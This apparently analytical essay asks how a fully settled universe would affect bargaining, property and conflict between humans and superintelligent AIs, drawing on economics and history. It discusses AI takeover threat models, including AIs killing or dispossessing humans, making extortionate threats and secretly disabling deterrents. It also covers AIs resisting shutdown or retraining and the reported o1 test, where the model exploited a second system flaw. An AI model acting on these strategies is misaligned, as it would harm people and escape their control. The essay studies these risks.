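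The journey would be much easier for AIs than for biological humans. The probes in this design carry a payload of only 30 grams, including the AI that runs them. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a ship with human couples and life support would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". Even a 500-tonne payload would take about 17 million times as much launch energy as a 30-gram one. The swarm could still provide that in about eight minutes, so energy might not stop a rich civilization from sending people. But the ship would have to keep working for millions of years. An AI could switch itself off during the trip, while Ord expects it to be particularly difficult for biological travellers.

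Humans might travel as information instead. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, thought a probe could carry the data needed to rebuild human bodies or minds when it arrived. Storage is no problem, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could hold all the world's data and the population of Britain. But the travellers would depend on a machine to rebuild them faithfully, and no one at home could check for millions of years.

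Copying also makes a poor safety valve, because a discontented person who sends a copy to another galaxy is still at home and still discontented. This might console people who wanted their way of life to survive somewhere, which was part of the appeal of emigration for religious minorities. But it wouldn't reduce the number of people competing for work or power at home, and the argument that western land raised eastern wages depended on migration reducing that number.

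Powerful groups might also close the exit because others wanted to use it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a dominant group that doesn't want the universe for itself but fears what escaped criminals or dissidents might do there. Its best way to stop them is to get there first and station "police probes" in most galaxies. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) conclude that competing groups will most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as they can. Domar found that in Russia, good land on the Volga gave landholders a reason to tie peasants to their estates. An open frontier in space could likewise lead rulers to tighten control over people who might otherwise have left.

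A treaty that divided the galaxies before the first launch, as Tomasik suggested, could close the exit even earlier. Sandberg warns that the ground rules have to be in place before the settlers lose contact. The treaty could still leave an exit for ordinary people by reserving some galaxies for later dissidents, much as the Homestead Act opened land that the government already owned. Without such a reserve, anyone who had no share at the time, including people not yet born, might need an owner's permission to settle.

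People who did get away might not be free when they arrived. A writer in The Space Review expected libertarians to welcome the chance to leave coercive governments and find land that nobody owned. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* argues that whoever ran a settlement would have a great deal of control, because almost every environment outside the Earth is deadly and settlers would need strict safety rules and each other's help to stay alive. This seems right for early settlements, where a settler who quarrelled with the people supplying the air would have almost nowhere else to go. It is less convincing for AIs, which need no air, or for a wealthy society with many separate habitats.

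### Galaxies out of reach of each other

The expansion of space eventually cuts the settlers off from one another too. Olson (2022) calculated how many messages a colony and its home galaxy could exchange before then. By his figures, light leaving today can cover at most 16.6 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and every voyage or message uses up part of that total. If a colony is *R* billion light years away and the settlers travel at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, their voyage uses *R*/*v* and each message uses *R*. The number of messages is therefore 16.6/*R* − 1/*v*.

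A colony in a galaxy 4 billion light years away, founded by settlers travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, could exchange 2.9 messages with home. This means it could report its arrival and get one reply, but its next message would never reach home. The Local Group is the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside it, about 6 million light years away, could exchange around 2,770 messages with home. A colony in a major supercluster 230 million light years away could exchange about 70.

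If settlement spreads at close to the speed of light, colonies in the outer half of the final radius will be founded too late to send a signal home. That region contains seven eighths of the total volume. Olson points out that a superintelligent AI concerned only with its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling it and would presumably stop before reaching it. An AI that valued distant galaxies for their own sake would keep going, and so would a chain of colonies in which each wanted the next galaxy for itself.

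War between two galaxies will become physically impossible once light can no longer travel between them, because no army can travel faster than light. A rough calculation from Ord's figures suggests that two galaxies now a billion light years apart will be permanently out of each other's reach in about 50 billion years. For galaxies now 100 million light years apart, it will take about 90 billion years. By around 150 billion years, each group or cluster of galaxies will be out of reach of all the others. Sandberg told Wiblin that the universe may be very peaceful on the largest scales for this reason.

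Galaxies would lose contact with each other while settlement was still under way. Travelling at the speed of light, settlers would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. By the time they had reached 90 per cent, each galaxy could affect only those now within about 500 million light years of it, perhaps 600,000 of the original 20 billion. So if settlers occupy all the reachable galaxies, they will take the last free ones when most owners can no longer reach each other. The frontier would close region by region, and no single war could ever be fought over the whole universe.

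A treaty made before departure is different, because all the parties would still live close together when the frontier closed. Sandberg thinks weapons are a terrible danger in Earth orbit, where everything is close and moving fast, whereas a target on Mars would have months to move out of a missile's way.

Expansion doesn't separate galaxies that gravity holds together. The Local Group's 55 galaxies will have merged into one by about 450 billion years from now, and some clusters contain a thousand or more. People and AIs inside each group could go on trading, arguing and fighting for as long as they had energy. Ord expects this era of isolation to contain most of the lives that will ever be lived, because the stars will burn for trillions of years and useful matter could last far longer. He thinks isolation would give each group more liberty, since no disaster or conqueror could arrive from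 outside. It would also keep out help and prevent anyone from leaving. Carneiro's defeated farmers could at least scrape a living at the edge of the desert, but a faction that lost a war in an isolated galaxy would find only empty space outside it.

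## Does a fully claimed universe set humans and AIs against each other?

Distance may eventually protect galaxies from one another, but it won't protect humans from a superintelligent AI in the same galaxy. Once everything has an owner, an AI that wants more resources can get them only by trading with other owners or attacking them. Whether that makes humans less safe depends on what the AI wants and what else it could have done before closure.

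### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Humans hold 10 units of resources. An AI can settle new space for a net gain of 9 units, or it can attack the humans. Attacking uses up 4 units and has an 80 per cent chance of capturing all 10, so its average net gain is 4 units (8 minus 4). Defending themselves uses up 1 of the humans' units.

If the AI can do only one of these things, it settles. Even certain victory over the humans would be worth only 6, so any threat to attack would be a bluff, and the humans keep their 10 units.

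After closure, if the two sides can't agree, the AI does better by attacking, which gives it an expected gain of 4 units, than by staying put and gaining nothing. The humans can then expect 1 unit (a 20 per cent chance of keeping 10, minus the 1 they use for defence). These disagreement payoffs add up to 5, so peace would save 5 units for the two sides to share. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. When both sides value every unit equally, as here, that means splitting the saving in half, so the AI gets 6.5 units and the humans 3.5. Closure therefore leads the humans to give up nearly two thirds of what they owned, even without any fighting.

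They could do worse. An AI that made one final offer and refused to discuss it could leave them with barely more than 1 unit.

The threat could also become credible before closure. The AI would prefer attacking once the best free territory was worth less than 4 to it, even if plenty of poor or distant territory remained.

If the AI has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, it loses 1 unit on average by attacking, so the humans keep all 10 whether or not the frontier is open. Just above 40 per cent, it gains on average by attacking, so its threat becomes credible and Nash's solution gives it about 2.5 units. A tiny improvement in the AI's weapons could therefore make the humans lose a quarter of their territory.

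If the AI can instead settle and attack at the same time, it gains 13 by doing both and only 9 by settling alone, so the open frontier never protected the humans and closing it does not put them in more danger. This case seems more likely for a superintelligent AI, because Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch would hardly keep it too busy to fight.

An open frontier might still restrain such an AI if war put its expansion at risk. Suppose that if the AI attacked, the humans would have an even chance of destroying the launch sites before the probes left. The AI would then lose 4.5 units on average, more than the 4 it could expect to win. But the humans would lose this protection once the probes left, long before closure by occupation.

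### Goals that run out and goals that don't

The example so far assumes that the AI values its last unit as much as its first. Economists call preferences like this linear in resources, because twice as many galaxies are twice as good. For other goals, extra resources soon stop being useful. An AI built to look after one planet might want nothing beyond a few nearby stars. If it had already settled 9 units, 10 more would be worth almost nothing to it, and it wouldn't use up 4 units trying to get them.

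It also helps if the humans are easy to satisfy. Suppose the AI still wants every unit, but the humans get most of what they want from the first. If all 10 units are worth 10 to them, the first is worth 9.5 and the other nine together are worth 0.5. Nash's solution now gives the AI 9 units and the humans 1. The AI gets more than its earlier 6.5, and the humans get 9.5 in value instead of 3.5. The total resources are still fixed, but the two sides' interests are far from zero-sum.

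Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a similar bargain between two groups. One wants a good society of a fairly familiar kind, and the other wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, the second gives up only one galaxy in about 20 billion, and both get a future close to the best they could hope for.

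Even if most wants are modest, who gets the last galaxies may depend on the wants that never run out. Someone who already has everything they can enjoy will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they still want more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to become much more important as people grow millions of times richer, and warn that the remaining wants may not be generous. Some people might want endless copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. That last wish is zero-sum, since only one rival can have the most.

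They also point out that it matters when the bargain is made. People who still lack ordinary comforts might be content with a deal that supplied those and little else, but once rich, the same people would care about every extra galaxy. This is a reason to divide the universe early, before the parties grow rich.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, doubts that AIs with modest goals would be the ones that mattered. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training them to do so rewards persistence. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one if that were the easiest way to get something done.

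His main example is o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In a hacking test, the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made that copy output the secret text. This is good evidence that training makes models persist at tasks they are given. It's much weaker evidence that an AI would want every galaxy, since a persistent AI can still have a goal that can be finished.

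### Trade between value systems

Humans and AIs might find bargains like the one between Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists, in which each side gives up what it cares about least. Forethought expects groups with different values to keep disagreeing about which resources they want, where, how soon and with how much risk. Humans might care far more about the Solar System than about a galaxy ten billion light years away, while an AI might value both equally. An owner who cared little about risk could take the distant galaxies that aliens might already occupy.

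Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals at once. If one group values only bliss and another values wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Similar goals are not always easier to combine. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If both sides have linear goals, the gains from this kind of trade are modest. If humans and an AI each owned half of the galaxies, the best possible bargain would use all of them in a way that was almost perfect for both sides, so each would get nearly 100 per cent of what it wanted instead of 50. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) concludes that two such partners can at most double what they get. An AI with strange goals would probably gain much less, because few uses of a galaxy would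 be nearly perfect for both it and humans.

Much larger gains are possible when many owners share a goal. In the 2026 essay's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values filling it with simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with happy civilizations, and doesn't value anyone else's simulations. Without a deal, everyone makes copies of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better. But each would do better still by filling their own galaxy with copies while the others kept the agreement, so the deal probably needs taxes or some other compulsion. Such a deal could help humans make good use of a small share of the universe, but it would extend to AIs only if they cared at least a little about the same things.

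None of these trades requires the two sides to be equally strong, but the stronger side will get more. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in compromises and sees no way around it. He advises a movement that expects to grow not to settle too early for too little. By the same reasoning, humans facing an AI that improves faster than they do should try to settle early. In the worked example, they keep all 10 units while the AI's chance of winning is 30 per cent, but only 3.5 once that chance reaches 80 per cent. Humans would like to sign at 30 per cent, but the AI would do better by waiting, or by breaking the agreement later.

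Some human values may also be hard to trade. Tomasik cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others on "sacred values", such as attachment to a holy place. Offering people money to give one up can make them less willing to compromise, though they sometimes accept another sacred value in return. Many humans might feel this way about Earth, so an AI's offer of a thousand galaxies for it might only offend them.

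### How threats could undo the gains

An AI that attacks the humans in the example does so to gain their 10 units. It might also threaten to do something that would gain it nothing, purely because they would hate it. Forethought's 2025 essay gives a hypothetical case in which one person cares a great deal about animals, and another can threaten to mistreat many of them unless the first hands over some of her wealth. Whether or not she pays, she would have been better off if the other person had never existed.

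Threats like this work by making disagreement worse. Suppose the AI could spend half a unit preparing a punishment that would leave the humans with −5 instead of 1 if talks failed. The disagreement payoffs would then be 3.5 for the AI and −5 for the humans, and Nash's solution would give the AI 9.25 units and the humans 0.75. The AI would have gained 2.75 units by spending half a unit on a threat it hoped never to carry out, and it might not have to spend even that if the humans gave in.

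Carrying out the threat would not help the AI once talks had failed, so humans might reasonably dismiss it as a bluff. But an AI might be able to commit itself in advance to carrying it out, which would make the threat credible. The technology that would let humans and AIs sign reliable contracts could therefore also make extortion more effective.

Carrying out a threat could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of successful trade. Suppose one unit of resources can produce a hundred times as much misery as happiness. Using 1 per cent of the universe to carry out threats would then cancel everything good in the other 99 per cent. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to those who make them. Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented this.

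If the frontier closes because the universe has been settled, threats could become less of a problem over very long distances, since nobody can threaten a galaxy their messages can no longer reach. A treaty made before departure doesn't give this protection, because the parties can still reach each other when they sign it.

### Would an AI spare humans a little?

The humans in the example keep 3.5 units because they could inflict heavy losses on the AI in a war. If they couldn't, they would depend on the AI's goodwill, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether the AI would leave them enough to live on.

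Yudkowsky argues that the size of space isn't enough to keep a superintelligent AI from bothering with Earth, contrary to what some optimists say. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its solar energy to leave a gap for us. That is the same fraction as $77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to most people who ask him for it.

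Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An indifferent AI could burn living things for fuel, and the extra energy might let it launch its probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. It would also have a motive unrelated to resources, because people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them for ever.

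Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AIs on human feedback, objected in a comment on that post. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano still thought there was about an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He worried less about indifference than about rival AIs grabbing resources to win a war with each other, weak AIs killing people during the takeover, or AIs that had some use for Earth in particular.

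Soares replied that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but that it might prefer an improved substitute to existing people, which he would count as killing us. He also expected a single AI to win quickly, with no long war over resources. The two sides agree that sparing humans would take very few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would end up wanting to, which nobody can yet reliably predict.

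Christiano's estimate of what an AI would lose by keeping Earth habitable looks reasonable. He guessed that doing so might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies lost a year, that delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion of what is within reach. After closure, delay no longer loses any galaxies, so that reason for harming humans disappears.

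Sparing Earth also takes a smaller share of the AI's energy as the AI expands beyond the Sun. If it owned 20 billion galaxies with 200 billion stars each, Earth's sunlight would be about one part in 10³¹ of its energy supply. If the AI cared slightly about humans, they could do surprisingly well. A billionth of the reachable universe is 20 galaxies, and even a trillionth is a fiftieth of a galaxy, which in one like the Milky Way means billions of stars. But a slight preference would not protect humans who already owned half of the universe, because an AI might leave them a few stars out of kindness and still want the rest.

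### Does scarcity make war more attractive?

The owners of a fully claimed universe would also slowly use up their fuel and could not find more. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) studies when this kind of scarcity leads to war. In the model, one country owns a resource that can run out, such as oil, and another buys it. Each year the buyer can also arm itself and invade. If it invades, it captures some of what is left and the war destroys the rest. The more it spends on arms, the more it captures.

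The answer depends on how strongly buyers react to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If a 1 per cent rise in price makes people buy half a per cent less, the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, halving the supply of oil makes the price four times as high, so the remaining oil is worth twice as much in total and there is more to gain by seizing it. At an elasticity of 2, halving the supply raises the price by only about 41 per cent, and the total value falls by 29 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that as a resource runs out, the buyer's best level of arms rises if the elasticity is below 1, as estimates for oil are, and falls if it is above 1.

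Applying this to AIs is an inference, but it suggests that an AI with linear goals has less to fight for as fuel runs down, because it values each unit the same however scarce resources become (an extremely high elasticity). In the worked example, once the humans have used up half of their 10 units, an attack that uses up 4 units and has an 80 per cent chance of success brings in only 4 on average, so the AI gains nothing. An AI that needs a fixed amount to keep going is content while resources are plentiful but could become desperate when they are scarce. Modest goals are therefore a good sign at closure, but less so a trillion years later. The same is true of humans, who need a minimum to survive.

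Scarcity can also make war come sooner. If many small firms own the oil, none considers how its sales affect the risk of invasion. Firms that expect an invasion sell faster, before they lose everything, which makes oil scarce sooner and brings the invasion closer. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". Humans who expected an AI to seize their galaxies might likewise burn their fuel early, even though saving it for a colder universe could have made it worth vastly more.

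A government that controls sales can slow them down and sometimes prevent the war, but it can also cause one. The government can't promise good prices in the future, so the buyer has to stay armed every year to keep its bargaining power. If that is expensive enough, the buyer will prefer to invade once. A single human authority that bargained for everyone might therefore make an AI less likely to attack or more likely to, depending on how much the AI had to spend to remain a threat.

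### What humans could still sell

Trade gives each side a reason to keep the other alive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages would make both humans and AIs safer. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

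In one illustration, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Contracts add a third choice, to trade and then meet again. Each round of trade brings each side only 3, but 1,667 rounds bring more than 5,000, and an attack would forfeit the later rounds. A promise not to shut AIs down would, by itself, do less to prevent attacks, because it would make AIs better off at humans' expense, and AIs could expect humans to break it later.

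The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally require more rounds. But with enough discounting, no number of rounds would suffice. If each side valued every round 0.1 per cent less than the one before, trading for ever would be worth 3,000, while attacking a peaceful partner would be worth 5,000. Cooperation also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Even when cooperation is possible, each side has to trust the other, because if one is going to attack, the other should too.

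There is some evidence that trade calms real conflicts. Salib and Goldstein cite a study finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims once traded. But both of those groups had something to sell, and humans might have nothing to sell to AIs.

Being worse than an AI at everything would not by itself make human work worthless. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to prepare her taxes in half an hour, faster than her accountant could, but she still comes out $200 ahead if she pays him $300 to do them and spends that time on legal work. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might be short of computer chips. It could pay humans to maintain its machines and keep all its chips for finding primes. Humans don't need chips to survive, so keeping them alive would not use up anything the AI badly needs.

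This stops working if humans use up the resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself, take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses, which did not always earn their hay once people had cars. He adds that the theory never guaranteed that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

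In a fully claimed universe, an AI would probably be short of energy and matter, since it could make more chips but not more galaxies. Humans need energy and matter to live, so their labour would be worth least to the AI just when it had nowhere else to expand. In the worked example, an attack is worth 4 to the AI but ends the humans' work, so work worth 5 to the AI over the long run would protect them, while work worth 2 would not.

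Humans could still sell resources. Buying them would spare the AI the damage of a war, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this protects humans only until the AI has bought what it wants. If humans leased galaxies instead, the payments would continue, but the AI would always have a reason to get rid of the humans, who would provide nothing except permission to use the galaxies.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might prolong this protection with an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources if an AI took over, much as Russia's "Dead Hand" could launch nuclear missiles after its leaders were dead. If the system would destroy half of the humans' 10 units, the AI's expected gain from attacking would fall from 4 to zero. But the humans would be relying on a threat of their own, and an AI that could secretly disable the system would no longer be deterred.

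## Could humans keep their share once nothing is left to claim?

A bargain with a superintelligent AI might leave humans with galaxies, but their ownership would have to last an extraordinarily long time. A claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. For humans to have even odds of still owning their galaxies in a billion years, the annual risk of losing them would have to stay below about 7 in ten billion.

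Native Americans came nowhere near keeping their share of land. In 1887, as the best free land in the West was running out, they held about 138 million acres under American law. By 1934 they held about 48 million, nearly half of it desert or semi-desert.

### How Native Americans lost land they legally owned

The Dawes Act of 1887, also called the General Allotment Act, let the president divide reservations into private plots. The head of a family usually got 160 acres, and other people got less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years before handing over full title. During that time, the owner could not sell the plot and paid no tax on it. Many of the act's supporters believed private ownership would protect Native people better than treaties had.

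Tribes lost the most land, about 60 million acres, through changes in the law. Once the members of a tribe had their plots, officials treated much of the remaining reservation as surplus and opened it to settlers. The tribes usually received some payment, but they often had no real power to refuse. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache would give up land only if three quarters of their men signed. In 1900 Congress took more than 2 million acres from them without enough valid signatures. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, and in 1903 the Supreme Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and ruled that it could override the treaty.

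Individual owners lost about 27 million acres more, roughly two thirds of all the land they had received, mostly through sales. Some sold because they were in debt or their plot was too dry to farm. Full title also brought property tax, and counties auctioned the land of people who couldn't pay. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Between 1917 and 1920 officials issued more than 17,000 full titles, some to people who had not asked for one and did not want it.

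Nobody knows how much of this was fraud, because a fraudulent sale looks much like an honest one in the records. In Oklahoma, county courts put local white men in charge of property belonging to Native children and to adults the courts called incompetent. Many of these men sold the land cheaply to friends or charged fees that used up its income.

The Osage, also in Oklahoma, had better protection. They kept the oil under their reservation in common and divided the income into 2,229 shares, which most owners could not sell but could leave to their heirs. In the early 1920s at least two dozen Osage people were murdered, in several cases so that white relatives by marriage would inherit their shares. In 1925 Congress barred people without Native ancestry from inheriting the shares of anyone who was at least half Osage.

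The parallel with humans and AIs is closest if AIs run the courts, the land registry and the police. Native owners had treaties, trusts and bans on sale, and people found ways around each. Pressure on their land also grew as other land became scarce, and pressure on human property might grow the same way in a fully claimed universe.

In other ways humans might be better placed. Native nations had no part in designing the American government, whereas humans will build the first superintelligent AIs and may be able to influence those AIs' goals. Congress also had to please millions of voters who wanted farms, and an AI might not face that pressure. But an AI that didn't care about humans might never change course in their favor, as Congress eventually did for Native nations. Some American voters and officials took the Native side, and in 1934 Congress stopped dividing reservations. The government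 now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, more than they had in 1934.

### Where defence protects an owner

Humans would not have to rely on an AI's goodwill if taking their galaxy used up more than the galaxy was worth. Suppose it is worth 10 units, and an attacker must use up five units of force to defeat each unit of defence. If humans put a little over 2 units into defence, any conqueror would lose more than it gained, even one with a thousand galaxies of its own. If the attacker needed only two units of force for each unit of defence, humans would have to put in more than 5 units, over half of everything they had.

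The usual reasons to expect defence to dominate are that the journey is long, the defender has early warning, and the owner can destroy what the attacker wants. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg argues that the advantage varies with scale in a complicated way. People spread through the solar system are safer than people crowded into Earth orbit, but if a civilization learned to travel easily between stars, it might be able to reach whole solar systems, and the advantage could return to the attacker. Across a galaxy, an attack might again take too long to arrange. Sandberg says the answer is very unclear and depends partly on physics nobody has worked out.

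If he is right, humans would probably be safer with one remote galaxy than with the same number of stars scattered among stars that belong to an AI. But even a remote galaxy might not keep them safe from AIs, because AIs would almost certainly run its defences and could attack from inside.

Sandberg also says that a threat to destroy the prize would not deter some attackers, such as a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and believes its neighbour is causing it.

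Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists three harms that strong defences would not stop. While unclaimed space remains, owners could waste resources racing for it. A civilization could fill its own territory with suffering, and its neighbours could not intervene. It might also discover a way to destroy everyone else. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether anyone could set this off. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilization with the best possible technology could do it deliberately.

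With enough owners, even very unlikely failures will happen somewhere. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one in a billion chance of turning into a place of enormous suffering, about 20 of them would.

### A guardian on every probe

Torres's warning that police in space would arrive too late applies even more strongly between galaxies. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. Any of them could then send a fleet, but each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. Forethought reports Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. A message from the Andromeda galaxy takes ten million times as long to reach the Milky Way.

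Contracts have the same problem. If an owner in Andromeda broke a promise, a partner in the Milky Way would keep honoring its side for more than two million years before finding out, and stopping then would punish the owner very little.

Forethought therefore proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that would act as police. The essay calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts and protects people and their property. The idea also appears briefly in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues.

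When the probe arrived, its guardian would make sure it remained more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would watch heavy industry and inspect any new superintelligent AI the colonists built. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Within those limits, the colonists could govern themselves however they liked. They could also ask the guardian to enforce a contract with another star system, which would solve the problem of the dishonest partner in Andromeda.

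The guardian would require every probe leaving the colony to carry a copy of it, so the system would spread as fast as settlement did. It might exempt probes that were slow or could not reproduce. But the first probe capable of winning a race for territory would have to carry a guardian, because a guardian sent later might never catch up.

A long chain of copies could accumulate errors. Suppose colonists crossed the Milky Way in hops of ten light years, so that the guardian on the far side was the ten-thousandth copy in its line. If each copying had a one in a million chance of introducing a serious fault, about 1 per cent of such lines would contain one by the end. Error correction can make copying far more accurate, so a mistake in the original design is probably the greater danger.

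Forethought asks for "100% reliability", by which it means an expected number of failures well below one across all civilizations and the whole future. If 20 billion galaxies each had a million settled star systems, keeping that number below 0.01 would require a risk of less than one in two billion billion for each system. No engineer has ever shown that a machine is that reliable, but Forethought hopes that backups and mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible.

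A working guardian would help humans most in a star system they share with much stronger AIs, where defence dominance helps them least. But their share would still depend on a stronger party following its instructions. The American government had a fairly clear legal duty as trustee of allotted land. In 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit by Native owners who accused it of mismanaging their land and money for more than a century.

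The code could also change. Forethought suggests that the guardians should accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote, but does not say who would vote. If every AI had a vote and could copy itself, humans would soon be a tiny minority. They could then lose their property lawfully, as the Kiowa did. Excluding AIs from the vote would avoid that but give them less reason to support the system.

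### The objections to guardians

Forethought's main worry is lock-in, where a code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress forever. But determined people would get around a code that was too narrow or too easy to change. It might therefore be worth delaying the first probes so that people can think about the rules for much longer. Waiting would put few galaxies out of reach, so the greater danger is that someone would launch early.

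Identical guardians would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the guardians will fail. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one will. A mixture is much better if a failure only means that some owners lose their property, but much worse if a single failure could let someone destroy the universe by triggering vacuum decay. Humans who mainly wanted to keep what they owned might therefore prefer a mixture, while those who mainly feared vacuum decay might prefer a single design.

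Most people would probably object first to the surveillance. A guardian might have to monitor every large industrial site, and perhaps what computers were running, to detect secret weapons and simulated suffering. Forethought says that no present government should have such power, and it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

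One way to limit surveillance is to end it once settlement is over and the galaxies have lost contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest, so the guardians could switch themselves off. If Ord is right that most lives will be lived in that era of isolation, only a small fraction of people would ever live under a guardian.

Forethought admits that if the guardian switched off, nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering. Nobody would be left to protect property within each galaxy either. Humans who shared a galaxy with AIs would lose their protector just when they could no longer leave or call for help. A guardian meant to protect the weaker party would have to stay on for as long as that party had anything worth taking.

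It would also have to remain stronger than every other AI in its colony. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a related proposal for keeping the peace between countries on Earth, has its guardian improve itself so that it can safely allow others to build more powerful AIs. If guardians in billions of distant colonies did this separately, they might gradually drift from the design that everyone had agreed to.

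Nobody can install guardians unless the strongest powers on Earth first agree to it, and no higher authority can make those powers keep their word. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China might keep a promise to share future resources. They could grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations. As with Salib and Goldstein's repeated trades, this would work only if both sides were patient. Each would also have to see what the other was doing, and a single act of cheating could not be enough for either to win.

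Strong defences could undermine this kind of deal, because a country that feels safe from retaliation has less reason to keep its promises. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences for that reason. Vulnerability might therefore help an agreement last before anyone leaves Earth, but owners would want strong defences once they had settled their galaxies.

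### Would ownership mean anything to a superintelligent AI?

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and lists the supplement on space under "Speculative Analysis". In the epilogue, people receive lasting claims to resources in space and can eventually sell them, and some end up buying other people's galaxies.

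One critic of the scenario accepts that the claims would last, but objects that rich people would therefore gain a permanent advantage by buying them up. Someone with a thousand galaxies could support roughly a thousand times as much life as someone with one. The critic points to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave ordinary people shares in state companies. Most people sold their shares cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled the companies.

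The supplement suggests making people wait before they can sell. Allotment had a 25-year waiting period, and about two thirds of the land still passed out of Native hands, though partly because officials cut the wait short. The critic would rather ban sales altogether, much as American law bans the sale of future Social Security payments. That would protect people from bad deals, but the Osage murders suggest that a ban on sales can endanger the owner. It would be safer if each share passed to other humans when its owner died, so that nobody else could gain from the death.

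Another reader of the scenario doubted that many people could sell their claims, since nobody on Earth would have enough money to buy them. That may be true of human buyers, but if AIs can buy claims, they could offer things that people want much more than a distant galaxy, such as a longer life.

*Dos capital* raises the more general worry that if AIs can own property, they will invest it better than humans and end up with nearly everything. This would happen while wealth was growing. If two equal fortunes grew at 5 per cent and 4 per cent a year, the slower one would be less than 1 per cent of the total after 500 years. But the number of galaxies is fixed once the frontier has closed. Humans who never sold their galaxies, and whose property rights held, would keep the same share however well the AIs invested.

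*On owning galaxies* argues that AIs would take humans' share, because property has always depended on power. The Spanish had the power to take the Aztecs' gold, so they took it instead of trading for it. If many AIs existed, they might respect each other's property to avoid war, but they would have no reason to include humans in the arrangement. Even if they did respect human contracts, they could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

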